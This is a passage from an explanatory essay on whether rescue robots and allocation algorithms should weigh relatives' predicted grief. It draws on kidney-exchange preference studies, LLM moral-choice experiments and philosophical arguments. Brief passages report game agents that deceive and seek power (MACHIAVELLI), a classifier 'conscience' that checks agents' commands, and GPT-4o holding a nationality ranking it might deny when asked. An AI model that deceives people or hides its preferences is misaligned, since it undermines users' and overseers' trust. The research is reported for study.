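A more cautious designer could have the robot compare harms first and consider feelings only when the result is close. Suppose the robot treats two people as tied if their chances of survival are within five percentage points, and then goes to the one whose death would cause more grief. If Spooner had a 45% chance and the girl 42%, it would go to the girl if her death would cause more grief. At 45% and 11%, it would go to Spooner without considering anyone's grief.

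The advantage of this rule is that designers know the most it can reduce the number of people saved. With a margin of five points, using feelings can lower the average by at most five people in every 100 such rescues. To send the robot to the girl in the film, the margin would have to be at least 34 points, which could lower the average by up to 34 people per 100 rescues. A small margin is also easy to defend if the errors in the robot's survival estimates are at least as large as the margin, since the estimates then give little reason to prefer either person.

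But a tie-breaker can still be unfair. Someone with no family would lose almost every close case, and a coin toss would treat them better, with the same limit on any extra harm. The tie-breaker makes more sense when the choice isn't between one person's life and another's. If two routes for an ambulance are equally fast and safe, the driver might as well take the one that frightens fewer people.

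The robot can also use predicted feelings as a limit, rejecting any option that would cause more than a certain amount of distress. This may work when there is a harmless alternative. At the river, somebody is left to drown under either option, so a strict limit could forbid both. If the limit fell between the grandmother's predicted grief and the parents', the robot would always go to the girl, even with a 1% chance of saving her. Such a limit is particularly arbitrary with ranking models because their scores have no natural zero.

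In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and other researchers adapted 25 text adventure games to test a related kind of limit. In these games, a player types commands to explore and solve puzzles. The researchers labelled actions that helped or harmed the player or other characters, because a game may reward theft or violence, or at least not punish it. The labels let them measure how an agent behaved as well as how many points it scored.

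The agents learned to play by trying commands and receiving points. A second model, trained on the ETHICS dataset to recognise wrongdoing, checked each command. If it rated a command as sufficiently wrong, the system lowered that command's value enough that the agent would normally choose another. Agents with this "artificial conscience" did less harm than agents without it and scored about as well.

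The agents were weak players by today's standards, and the conscience classified actions as wrong or not wrong without predicting how anyone would feel about them. It also worked from short descriptions of single actions, so it could miss harm caused by several steps that each looked harmless. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, but it showed that engineers could add a limit without retraining the moral classifier for each game.

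Some of the same researchers helped build a larger test, MACHIAVELLI, in 2023. It uses 134 choose-your-own-adventure games and measures deception, the pursuit of power and damage to other characters' wellbeing. Agents trained only to score points tended to behave worse. Instructing a language model to act morally, or giving an agent a conscience, reduced the harm but often lowered the score somewhat. Companies now use a similar arrangement with LLMs, in which a separate model blocks certain requests or answers. These filters usually check for dangerous or prohibited content, such as instructions for making a weapon, so their success is little evidence that a robot could set a sensible limit on grief.

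Games also usually offer the player a harmless move. An agent that isn't allowed to rob a shopkeeper can try another door instead. A rescue robot that finds two people drowning has no harmless move, because both will drown if it leaves.

### Handing the choice to a person

A system can also use predicted feelings to recognise decisions it shouldn't make alone. The Nao robot already hands some decisions to an overseer, though because of fixed duties rather than predicted distress.

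Designers would have to decide what triggers the handover. The strength of predicted grief is a poor trigger for a rescue robot, because almost every death it might fail to prevent would devastate somebody. It would probably be better for the robot to ask for help when the harm count and the predicted feelings favour different people, and act alone when they favour the same person. It could also ask for help when its prediction is very uncertain, if it can recognise this.

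JCVI's 2026 decision shows how a handover can work when there is time. The committee heard from bereaved families and received estimates of wider benefits, such as better school attendance. Its method for calculating cost-effectiveness left out these benefits and most of what the families described, but JCVI still considered the families' accounts alongside the other evidence. It was unsure whether vaccinating teenagers who had missed the vaccine as babies would be cost-effective, but it strongly supported offering it to them on grounds of fairness. It passed the estimates of wider benefits to the health department and said ministers might want to consider them.

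Al-Janabi and colleagues similarly suggest showing policymakers the patient's benefits and the relatives' benefits separately, as well as the total. Policymakers can then see whether a treatment looks worthwhile only because patients have large families, and decide whether that is a good enough reason. An LLM that advises someone about a dying parent's treatment could likewise describe the likely medical results and how relatives might feel without combining them into one score.

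Separate figures don't guarantee a better decision. A minister may give too much weight to a moving story or a large petition, and someone who trusts a machine may accept whatever it lists first. If an LLM wrongly predicts that a brother will never forgive the decision, the person it advises could give in to a reaction that never comes. Handing the choice to a person gives responsibility to someone who can explain it, but that person still has to weigh grief against harm.

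At the river, handing the decision to a human operator may also take too long. Suppose every ten seconds of delay reduces each person's chance of survival by a tenth. A 30-second call would lower Spooner's chance from 45% to about 33% and the girl's from 11% to 8%. If the operator then agreed with the robot's original choice to save Spooner, the call would have caused about 12 more deaths in 100 such rescues, which nobody could justify just to have a human confirm that choice.

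A city could instead have a public body choose the robot's rule before anyone is in danger. The city's engineers could use a feeling predictor to find the cases in which families would probably object most strongly to a harm-counting rule, and the body would have months to discuss them. The robot would then follow the chosen rule, but it might still face a case that nobody had thought to discuss.

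## Learning the weights from people's choices

A public body could also set the robot's rule without predicting anyone's feelings. It could show people pairs of possible victims, ask whom they would save, and fit a model to the answers. The robot would then use the model to choose in new cases, including ones nobody had thought to discuss. Engineers wouldn't need to decide how much grief equals one death, because people make their own trade-offs when they pick whom to save.

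### Choosing between kidney patients

Some people who need a kidney have a friend or relative who is willing to donate one but isn't compatible. A kidney exchange lets these pairs trade donors so each patient gets a compatible kidney. Software picks the trades because there are too many possible combinations for people to search. Committees usually decide which patients get extra priority.

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) tested a way for the public to set these priorities. They asked 100 online workers to name four features of a patient that a kidney policy morally ought to consider, and four that it ought not to. Age got 80 mentions in favour, though the instructions had used it as an example. Health-related behaviour, such as diet and drug use, got 53, and general health got 44. Having dependents was fourth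 with 18. The researchers kept the top three and dropped dependents, the only one of the four that concerned the patient's family.

Each feature had two possible values, which made eight imaginary patients. Another 289 workers then saw all 28 pairs of these patients and chose who in each pair should get a single kidney.

To turn the 8,092 choices into weights, Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each patient a score, p:

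P(people choose patient i over patient j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

If one option's score is four times the other's, it has an 80% chance of being chosen. This is the logistic formula from ranking models, rewritten with f as the logarithm of p. The software finds the scores that best fit the recorded choices, and the researchers set the highest score to 1.

| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other health problems | Comparisons won | Score |
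|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | One drink a month | None | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | One drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | Five drinks a day | None | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | One drink a month | None | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | Five drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | One drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | Five drinks a day | None | 24% | 0.011 |
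| 70 | Five drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

The adapted algorithm first finds the largest number of patients it can match. It then runs again to find the set of trades that reaches this number with the highest total score, so the scores only break ties. Freedman and colleagues limited the scores to this role because the workers had never said whether they would save two patients they favoured over three they didn't.

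The researchers then simulated five years of a kidney exchange, 20 times with each version of the algorithm. Both versions matched about 62% of patients overall. The standard version matched every type of patient at about that rate, while the adapted one matched the top type nearly twice as often as the bottom type. Almost all of the difference was among the pairs that are hardest to match, in which the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB.

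So a tie-breaker can leave the number of transplants unchanged and still greatly affect who gets one. Freedman and colleagues don't recommend using their weights in a real exchange. They would first want to involve patients, donors and medical staff, and to include more than two possible ages.

### Scores are not values of lives

In the table, the top patient's score is 4.2 times that of the second, who differs only in having had skin cancer. That ratio is slightly above the break-even weight in the river example. If a designer treated the scores as the values of lives, the robot would save a healthier person with an 11% chance of survival instead of someone who has had skin cancer and has a 45% chance.

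But as with the Moral Machine results, the scores measure how many people prefer a patient, not how strongly they prefer that patient. A ratio of 4.2 means that about 81% of people would pick the healthier patient if they had to choose.

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes this as the main limitation of the kidney study. Freedman and colleagues saw the problem too. When they replaced their scores with nearly equal ones in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, the algorithm matched almost the same proportions of each type. The order of the scores is enough to break ties, but the choice in the river case isn't a tie.

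Researchers could measure a break-even weight by varying the odds. They could keep Spooner's chance at 45%, lower the girl's from 45% in steps, and record when each respondent stops choosing her. Someone who stops at 15% gives her life three times the weight of his. The kidney study didn't include such questions.

### A vote among 1.3 million players

Noothigattu and colleagues built their own system from 18 million choices by 1,303,778 Moral Machine players. They estimated the weight each player gave to each feature of a crash, such as the number of girls or whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. They then averaged all the players' weights into a single model in advance, because a car in a crash has no time to consult a million separate models. The car would use this model to score each option and choose the one with the highest score.

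The researchers proved that most common voting rules would pick the same option when applied to this summary model. Averaging could still distort the result, so they also estimated the outcome of a vote using the separate models. The two methods agreed in 98.2% of test cases with two options and 95.1% of cases with ten.

Those figures show that the shortcut works, but not that the system chooses well, or even that it has learned each player's preferences. Players gave only about 14 answers each. In a test with artificial voters whose true preferences the researchers knew, the system found the right winner 84.3% of the time with 30 answers per voter and 92.4% with 100.

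The system is a last resort for when a car can't avoid a crash and the law doesn't settle what it should do. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that their data leave out probabilities and degrees of harm, which would be a serious fault in the river case. Moral Machine players tended to spare a girl over a man, so a robot using the averaged weights would probably swim to her however small her chance of survival was, as it would under Ethical Valence Theory.

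Some of the same researchers applied the method to 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh that sends donated food to organisations such as food pantries. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many of them compared up to 100 pairs, and the resulting models predicted about 90% of their choices. A small group who know the problem well may be better voters than a million visitors to a website. However, the charity can also correct a bad decision the following week.

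### Asking an LLM instead

LLMs have already learned from a huge amount of human writing about right and wrong, so engineers might hope to skip the survey. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), presented at a conference in June 2026, tested whether LLMs choose kidney patients as people do. It gave nine LLMs the same questions that people had answered in earlier studies, including Freedman's.

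When two patients differed only in age or drinking, the models usually agreed with most people, who favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers. The models' choices varied more when only the number of dependents differed. Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer dependents, unlike most people. GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models preferred patients with more dependents, as most people did, but departed from people's choices when the patients also differed in age and drinking.

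This feature is the closest to Spooner's "somebody's baby", because it concerns what happens to other people if the patient dies. But it measures their need for the patient more than their grief. An elderly widow may have no dependents and still have five children who love her.

The models also combined features differently than people did. On Freedman's 28 pairs, people generally put age before drinking, but many models did the reverse. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker, whatever the patients' ages and health. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. People were more flexible, and might choose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had been seriously ill.

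In other cases that divide people, the models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add and the hours a patient could work afterwards, and less to time on the waiting list and obesity. The models also tended to count past crimes against a patient, whatever the other features were.

People's answers varied much more from person to person than each model's answers varied from run to run. Across 14 pairs, 17.3% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with between 0.2% and 6.2% of each model's answers over 60 runs. Dickerson and colleagues argue that a model's range of answers matters, even though a single model isn't a population, because a hospital would probably put the same question to the same model many times. This is a fair argument if the hospital wants the model to represent public opinion, but a hospital that wants consistent treatment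 may prefer less variation.

When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, people chose it fairly often in all kinds of cases, but most models almost never did. Rewording the option, for example as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information", made little difference for most models. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the coin flip more often than the other models, but still much less often than people did.

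The nine models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may weigh these features differently. The study provides stronger evidence that agreement on easy cases doesn't guarantee agreement on hard ones. A hospital that tested a model only on cases with obvious answers would miss most of these differences.

### Training on a few thousand choices

Dickerson and colleagues also trained four smaller LLMs on 3,960 decisions, 30 from each of 132 people, and tested them on ten more from each person. The most accurate model, Qwen-3-14B, improved from 58.0% to 76.7% when it had to choose one patient, and from 45.2% to 65.8% when it could also flip a coin.

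This is a large gain from little data, but a decision tree did about as well, with 77.6% and 64.4%. A decision tree reaches an answer through a short series of questions, such as whether one patient is much older, and a regulator can read every step. If designers have already listed the features that matter, they have little reason to use an LLM for the choice itself.

The trained LLMs flipped coins much more often, but mostly in different cases from people. People had made a choice in more than 60% of the cases where the LLMs flipped a coin, and the LLMs missed more than three-quarters of the cases where people flipped one.

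### A bias towards inaction

How a question is worded can affect an LLM's answer as much as the patients in the question. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several LLMs with Americans on realistic dilemmas. When someone could break a moral rule to bring about a better result, the LLMs favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Most also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse when the researchers rephrased the question.

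At the river, the robot must choose between two rescues, so a preference for inaction doesn't favour either person. But an LLM might answer "no" to "Should the robot leave Spooner to rescue the girl?" and "no" again if the names were swapped. Engineers would have to ask both versions of the question and treat contradictory answers as a warning. Cheung and colleagues trace these biases to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot, so the biases may not reflect anything in human writing about such dilemmas.

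### Do LLMs value some nationalities more?

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and other researchers asked LLMs to choose between outcomes, including different numbers of lives saved in different countries. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it might deny this preference if asked directly.

The researchers calculated this exchange rate by fitting a curve for each country:

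U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

Here N is the number of lives saved, U is how strongly the model favours the outcome, and a and b are constants that the researchers fit to its choices. Suppose a is 1 for both countries, and b is 2.3 for the first and 0 for the second. Saving one life in the first country then scores 2.3, about the same as saving ten in the second, because ln(10) is about 2.3.

Critics replied that the model had been forced to choose. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-4o rated its preference between the same countries on a scale. The model chose the midpoint, labelled "No preference", for every pair, but a ranking reappeared when the researchers removed that option. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that 24 language models commonly gave neutral answers when researchers allowed them. On questions about stated preferences, neutral answers made up between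 48% and 100% of each model's answers.

LLMs are often neutral here but rarely flip a coin over a kidney. This is probably because companies have trained them not to rank nationalities, while the kidney questions present age and drinking as reasons for a choice. Flipping a coin also decides who gets the kidney, unlike declining to state a preference.

Another reply is that the rankings are real but don't motivate the models. Zhou and Ackerman (2026, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*) found that seven newer LLMs ranked outcomes consistently. They then asked each model for essays and other texts, and told it that a sponsor would fund a given outcome if its text won a competition. A panel of other LLMs judged the texts without seeing the promised outcomes. Texts written for an outcome the model had ranked high won 51.2% of comparisons with texts written for one it had ranked low,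 which is indistinguishable from chance.

The models could write better, since telling them to try hard produced the better text 76.8% of the time. They also wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful. So the consequences of winning can affect their work, but their finer rankings apparently don't.

These replies make it less likely that GPT-4o was secretly trying to save Japanese people. They are less reassuring about a system that allocates kidneys, because it has to choose between people, much as the models did in the original experiment. If a hospital gave it the patients' nationalities and allowed no neutral answer, its ranking of nationalities could decide who gets a kidney. The hospital should at least withhold nationality and allow ties.

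### Matching one medic's judgement

In 2022 DARPA, the US military's research agency, started In the Moment, a programme on algorithms for decisions on which trusted experts disagree. It has concentrated on triage, in which medics decide whom to treat first. The programme tries to match an algorithm to a particular decision-maker instead of to an average, and studies whether people are more willing to hand decisions to an algorithm that decides as they would.

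*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) presents 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes of a decision-maker. One attribute, moral desert, concerns whether a medic gives lower priority to people who are to blame for what happened. The researchers described an attribute in the prompt and asked an LLM to decide accordingly. This moved the choices of several LLMs, including Llama 2, towards that attribute without extra training.

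The result shows that an LLM can follow a description of someone's priorities, but not that a particular medic would agree with its decisions. The models are now old and the set of scenarios is small. Dickerson and colleagues instead gave LLMs examples of one person's choices about kidney allocation, and found that the LLMs did not recover that person's preferences. A written description may work better, but someone has to write it accurately.

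Even if an algorithm matched a medic's choices perfectly, a casualty's treatment would depend on which medic it copied. Treatment already depends on which medic responds, but an algorithm could apply one medic's priorities in thousands of emergencies.

### Are survey answers considered values?

A person's quick choice between two patients may not match the rule they would want hospitals to follow. Harris's objection to the Moral Machine survey also applies to the voting system. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) criticises that system for using survey data as a proxy for moral facts. Discussing later research on the same data, *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) argues that leaving out race is itself an ethical choice that the players' answers can't justify.

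Noothigattu and colleagues reply that philosophers have debated the right principles for centuries, and a machine may have to act before the debate is settled. They consider society's choices a reasonable fallback when principles and laws don't settle a case. They also hope to add more principles over time, which would leave fewer cases to be decided by vote.

Freedman and colleagues answer part of the objection better. They asked people which features ought to count before asking whom they would save. This let participants think about the general rule as well as particular cases, and reject a feature that might still influence their choices. Most did not think race was acceptable, and the researchers left it out. The method doesn't remove every bias, since a permitted feature can be more common in one group than another.

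### Answers that change

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people the same questions about which of two patients should get a kidney in ten sessions over two weeks. Their larger study analysed 52 people. Participants departed from their own usual answer at most 1% of the time on three pairs of patients where almost everyone agreed, and 12% to 14% of the time on three contested pairs. Only five people never changed an answer.

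In one contested pair, the first patient would gain 25 years of life and had waited five years for a kidney, while the second would gain 20 years and had waited seven. They also differed in weight, elderly dependents and how much they could work afterwards. People chose the first patient in 63% of answers.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain why people changed their answers. They took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, and they changed their minds more often when their other choices suggested that they valued the two patients almost equally. If they did value the patients almost equally, a reversal may do little harm by their own standards.

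Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of this noise to cancel out when they combine many voters. That is plausible for random changes of mind, but a bias that most voters share won't cancel out. Combining voters also doesn't help an algorithm that copies one person. Before building an algorithm that copies a medic, engineers should ask the medic the same questions on several days and see which answers stay the same.

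### What an average hides

Suppose researchers put the questions with varying odds to 100 people. Sixty ignore age and would send the robot to the girl only if her chance were at least as good as Spooner's, so they give her a weight of 1. The other forty would send it to her as long as her chance was at least 5%, so they give her a weight of 9. The average weight is 4.2, which is just high enough for the robot to go to the girl when her chance is 11%, although 60 of the 100 people would send it to Spooner.

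A designer can avoid this mistake by using the median weight or by counting votes on the case itself, but then the same forty people lose every time. Drawing lots in proportion to the votes would give them some influence, but would save about 31 people in 100 such rescues instead of 45.

Neither method represents respondents who think nobody should rank the two people, because a forced choice makes them look the same as respondents with a weak preference. An option to treat both people equally would reveal the difference, as it did in Bigman and Gray's experiments.

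Indecision is therefore useful information, but it can mean several things. A person who flips a coin may think both patients have an equal claim, be unable to compare them, or want to know more. In an article from his university (Fetzer 2026, *Who gets the kidney?*), Hosseini suggests that people may also not want to be responsible for the outcome. A survey should ask which reason applies. If people think the claims are equal, a lottery makes sense. If they want more information, the system should look for it or hand the decision to a person.

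An LLM that advises a doctor could report this disagreement, for example that 37% of answers in the contested pair above favoured the other patient. If it gave only a confident recommendation, the doctor might not realise that the choice was open to dispute.

### Choices compared with feelings

A model of people's choices replaces both a feeling predictor and a combination rule, but like the Moral Machine survey, it doesn't show people's reasons. It can't account for the number of mourners unless the survey used to fit it mentioned them. Freedman and colleagues list eight candidate features for setting priorities, and none concerns mourners.

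The two methods also need different tests. Researchers can compare a forecast of grief with what bereaved parents later report. They can check whether a model of people's choices predicts new choices, but a model that exactly reproduced the choices of a prejudiced public would get a perfect score.

People's choices may also reflect their mistakes about feelings. Someone who favours the girl because he believes her parents would never be happy again is relying on his own forecast of their feelings. The model will learn how that forecast affects his choice without recording the forecast itself.

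Researchers could give people better information before they choose. One group could read what bereaved parents report about their lives years after a child's death, while a second read nothing, and both would then answer the questions with varying odds. If the first group accepted much lower odds of saving the girl than the second, designers could use its answers to set her weight in advance, so the robot wouldn't have to estimate grief when it reached the river.

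## Whose feelings should count

Anyone who sets a weight for grief also has to decide whose grief to count. Suppose two patients need the last bed in an intensive care unit. Each has a 45% chance of surviving with the bed and no chance without it. One has nine close relatives, and the other has outlived his whole family.

A harm-counting rule treats the two patients alike. A rule that adds third-party grief values each option like this:

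value of treating a patient = chance of survival × (1 + number of mourners × weight of each mourner's grief)

If each mourner's grief counts as a fifth of a death, treating the patient with relatives is worth 0.45 × 2.8 = 1.26, and treating the isolated patient is worth 0.45. At a thousandth of a death per mourner, the values are about 0.454 and 0.450, and the isolated patient still goes untreated. When the chances are equal, the person with more mourners gets the bed at any weight above zero.

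A large weight on grief also hurts the isolated man when he has the better chance of survival. If each mourner's grief counts as a fifth of a death, his chance has to be 2.8 times the other patient's for him to get the bed. If the other patient had a 36% chance, he would lose the bed even if it were certain to save him.

### How many people a death leaves bereaved

Nine relatives is a realistic number. Verdery, Smith-Greenaway and colleagues (2020) estimated how many Americans would lose a close relative for each death from COVID-19 in *Tracking the reach of COVID-19 kin loss with a bereavement multiplier*. They took simulated family trees of Black and White Americans, infected people at random, and simulated deaths at rates that depended on age. They then counted the surviving relatives and repeated the process 40 times. The table gives the median results.

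| Who the survivors lost | Survivors per death, both groups | White Americans | Black Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| A grandparent | 4.01 | 3.95 | 4.43 |
| A parent | 2.15 | 2.12 | 2.36 |
| A brother or sister | 2.04 | 2.07 | 1.80 |
| A husband or wife | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| A child | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Any of these | 8.91 | 8.86 | 9.18 |

The two groups differ little, and the ranges of the simulated results overlap. If each mourner's grief counted as a fifth of a death, the average Black patient's life would count about 2% more than the average White patient's. Which group's lives count more depends on how much weight each kind of relative gets. If a grandchild's grief counted a tenth as much as anyone else's, the totals would be about 5.3 for White patients and 5.2 for Black patients. A designer who meant only to decide how much grandchildren grieve would also reverse which race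 the rule slightly favours.

Differences between individuals are much larger. Verdery and colleagues cite research that found about 7% of older Americans have neither a living spouse nor a living child. The figure is 1–2% in South Korea and China, and 10–11% in Switzerland and Ireland. Some of these people have siblings or close friends, but the simulation left out friends, step-relatives and unmarried partners. It also couldn't distinguish a loving son from an estranged one. A robot that used the same categories could classify a man as isolated even if he had a devoted partner he never married.

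The estimate applies to COVID-19, which mostly kills older people, and nearly half of the bereaved relatives are grandchildren. On this count, a grandfather with a wife, two children and six grandchildren has nine mourners, while a 12-year-old girl with two parents and a brother has three. If every mourner counted equally, the grandfather's life would be worth 2.8 and the girl's 1.6, which is not what Spooner meant by "somebody's baby". To put the girl first, the rule would need an estimate of how badly each person would grieve, and nobody has shown that a model can predict this.

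### Arguments for leaving grief out

Many people believe that everyone's life has equal worth, regardless of who loves them. The isolated patient has as much to lose as the other patient, and it seems wrong to tell him that he will die because nobody would miss him. This objection is close to Rawls's point about the separateness of persons, but it is more about the man's equal standing than about adding up different people's feelings, because a rule that counted only the saddest mourner would be just as insulting to him.

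The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a more precise objection in The New York Review of Books in 1976, when he tried to explain why a Texas law school had been wrong to exclude Black applicants even if most Texans preferred segregation. A utilitarian who adds up preferences seems to treat everyone equally, because each preference counts according to its strength. Dworkin thought this equality disappears if the sum includes external preferences, which are about what other people get, as well as personal preferences, which are for one's own enjoyment of something.

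In one of Dworkin's examples, a town can afford either a swimming pool or a theatre. Some residents who don't swim want the pool anyway, because they admire athletes. If the town counts their preference, each swimmer benefits from someone else's wish as well as their own, which he calls "a form of double counting". In another example, healthy racists want scarce medicine to go to white patients. If officials count that wish, Black patients get less medicine because other people think less of them.

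Grief is hard to classify as a personal or external preference. A mother's wish that her son should get the bed is external, but she herself will suffer if he dies. Dworkin discusses a similar case, in which a white student prefers white classmates. This preference is about the student's own company, but Dworkin considers it "parasitic" on an external one because it often comes from contempt for Black people. The mother's suffering depends on her love for her son in much the same way.

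Dworkin objects to a person's chances depending on the respect or affection others have for him. Love is a far better motive than contempt, but the objection applies to both. He also points out that the people who lose out may be unable to restore the balance with preferences of their own. For example, a man with no family can't find nine people to mourn him.

This seems right about the mother's wishes but less convincing about her suffering, since a woman who becomes severely depressed after her son's death has lost something of her own, whatever caused the depression. But Dworkin's argument is about the reasons an official may use to disadvantage someone. We can accept that her suffering is as bad as anyone else's and still think a hospital shouldn't use it to decide who gets a bed.

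### Separate spheres in health care

Some bioethicists would exclude such benefits because they think medicine has its own purpose. The philosopher Michael Walzer argued that different goods belong to separate spheres, each with its own grounds for distribution. On this view, medical need should decide who gets medicine, not wealth or fame.

The bioethicist Dan Brock applied the idea to hospitals. In *Are Indirect Benefits Relevant to Health Care Allocation Decisions?*, a review of the debate, du Toit and Millum (2016) credit Brock's *Separate spheres and indirect benefits* with separating two questions. The first is whether benefits other than health should count. For example, back surgery relieves pain, which is a health benefit, and may let the patient play tennis again, which isn't. The second is whether benefits to people other than the patient should count.

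Grief mostly raises the question of whether to count harm to people other than the patient. Depression and heart disease in bereaved parents are health losses, so a hospital that considers only health, as the separate spheres view requires, could still count them. That view is a good reason to ignore a patient's salary, but the hospital needs a further argument to ignore depression in a patient's mother.

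That argument requires a clear line between direct and indirect benefits, which is hard to draw. Brock defines a direct benefit as one that matches the purpose of providing the resource. Du Toit and Millum object that people can describe the purpose in different ways. If a rescue robot's purpose is to save lives, the parents' relief is an indirect benefit, but if its purpose is to prevent suffering, their relief is a direct one. The philosopher Frances Kamm suggests asking what the resource was designed to do, but some resources, such as kidneys, weren't designed. Du Toit and Millum prefer a definition they also find in Kamm's work, in which a direct benefit goes to the person who needs and receives the resource. Benefits that others get as a result are indirect.

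Kamm's case against counting indirect benefits draws on Kant's principle that we must not treat people merely as means. If a hospital gives a bed to a woman instead of an isolated man because her survival will spare nine people grief, it values her partly for what she does for them. It denies him the bed because he is not useful to anyone in that way.

Du Toit and Millum reject four arguments against counting indirect benefits. In their example, two patients need the only dose of a cure, and one is a surgeon who will save five other people. It is hard to believe that those five lives are irrelevant to the choice. They think that when counting an indirect benefit seems wrong, some other feature of the case explains why. For example, favouring employed patients over unemployed ones with the same prognosis seems unfair, but perhaps partly because people with jobs are usually better off already.

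Their explanation supports the isolated patient's claim to the bed. He is probably lonelier than the man with nine relatives, so a rule that counts grief takes the bed from someone who already had less. That is a reason not to count grief in his case, even if a hospital is right to count the surgeon's five patients.

### Arguments for counting it

The argument for including relatives is that they suffer too, so a rule that ignores them leaves out suffering its designers know will happen. *Cost-effectiveness, pharmaceutical pricing and the value flower* asks why, if the aim is to improve people's health, an equally real improvement should count for less because it happens to a patient's family.

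But if a health service with a fixed budget counts the family's losses, it must also count the losses to the families of other patients whose care it can no longer fund. *A Framework for Including Family Health Spillovers in Economic Evaluation* gives an example with treatments that cost £2 million each. At £20,000 per unit of health, that money could have produced 100 units for other patients, plus an assumed 16 units for their carers. A treatment therefore has to produce more than 116 units in total to be worth funding.

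Suppose one treatment gives its patients 95 units of benefit and their carers 30, while another gives its patients 105 and their carers 5. If the threshold for funding lies between the two totals, the first passes with 125 and the second fails with 110, although the second does more for patients. Counting carers has then moved money from one group of patients to another. *Caring for Carers* treats this as a question of fairness that measurements of carers' health can't settle. For example, giving priority to the worst-off patients may favour a different treatment than producing the most health overall.

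Dependent children have a stronger claim than adult mourners. A six-year-old whose mother dies also loses the person who feeds her, takes her to school and notices when she is ill. She would need this care even if she felt little for her mother, so Dworkin's objection to counting affection doesn't apply. A designer could count this loss as a harm to the child without predicting anyone's feelings.

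Such losses are unevenly distributed. Research reported by USC Today estimated that Black children made up 20% of American children who lost a parent to COVID-19, though they are 14% of the country's children. Verdery and colleagues found similar numbers of bereaved relatives per death in the two groups they studied, so the gap probably reflects more deaths among Black parents, or deaths at younger ages. A hospital that ignored dependants would miss part of the pandemic's harm to these families.

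However, relatives can take the child in and the state can support her, though neither can give her back her mother. Nobody can do anything for the childless patient who dies because the mother got the bed. So before it changes who survives, a government that wants to protect orphans should look at what it gives them after a parent dies.

### What hospitals and transplant services have done

In 1962, a committee in Seattle openly favoured patients with families when it chose who would receive dialysis. Swedish Hospital had opened the world's first outpatient dialysis centre, which had room for 17 patients. About 10,000 Americans died of kidney failure each year. According to du Toit and Millum, doctors screened the candidates, and the committee then excluded anyone who was over 45 or couldn't pay. It compared the rest by marital status, number of dependants, income, education and occupation,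 among other features. It favoured parents, educated people and those with jobs.

People came to call the committee the "God Committee". Some critics thought that ranking patients by their value to society violated equality. Others accepted social value as a reason in principle but expected the practice to do more harm than good. The committee's list shows why, because it included income and education as well as having children to support, and a committee that considers all of these can easily end up choosing people like its own members.

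Organ allocation later became very different from this. In 2014, the United Network for Organ Sharing, which distributes donated organs in the United States, ranked compatible patients by medical urgency and prognosis, time spent waiting, and distance from the organ. Du Toit and Millum found similar policies in Britain, Australia and New Zealand, none of which appeared to count benefits to other people. Transplant services often revise their rules, so these policies may have changed since then.

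A patient who needs a kidney may get one from a willing relative, either directly or through an exchange, while a patient with no family or close friends has to rely on the waiting list. If the list also favored patients whose deaths would cause more grief, the isolated patient would be at a disadvantage twice.

Health planners count some indirect benefits. The US government's 2005 plan for pandemic influenza gave the first vaccines to people who make vaccines and medicines or deliver health care, because they would help limit the pandemic's effects. This resembles the case of the surgeon who saves five patients. A nurse gets priority because she can treat others, whether or not she has a large family.

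### Sympathy for one victim and for outsiders

A designer who counts feelings could include the public's as well as the family's. The isolated patient might then gain some support, since strangers can feel sorry for a man who has nobody. But public sympathy may depend on things that have little to do with how much anyone stands to lose.

Psychologists have long reported that people give more to one identified victim, such as a named child, than to many victims described only by a number. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007, *Sympathy and callousness*) taught people about this discrepancy in a series of field experiments. Participants then gave less to identified victims and no more to those described only by a number, so total giving fell.

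The finding is now in doubt. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one failed attempt to repeat the study, by Maier and colleagues in 2024. In that attempt, identifying the victim explained almost none of the variation in giving, and the upper end of the confidence interval was 0.3%. A 2016 review by Lee and Feeley found that identified recipients, especially children, received more, so the effect may exist in some settings. But engineers don't know how large the bias is, so they shouldn't build in a correction for it.

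At the river, both people are right in front of the robot, so this bias wouldn't favour either of them. It matters more when a city chooses between paying for a dramatic rescue and for guard rails that would prevent several crashes, because nobody can name the people the guard rails would save.

People also tend to feel less empathy for outsiders. Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2025) tested whether LLMs reproduce this pattern in *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups*. They used 6,050 short accounts of real events, such as feeling sad after many job rejections. Each model was told to answer as a member of some group, such as a white person, and to predict from 0 to 100 how strongly the person in the account had felt the emotion. The researchers varied the race or ethnicity, nationality or religion of both the model's persona and the person in the account,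 but kept the event the same.

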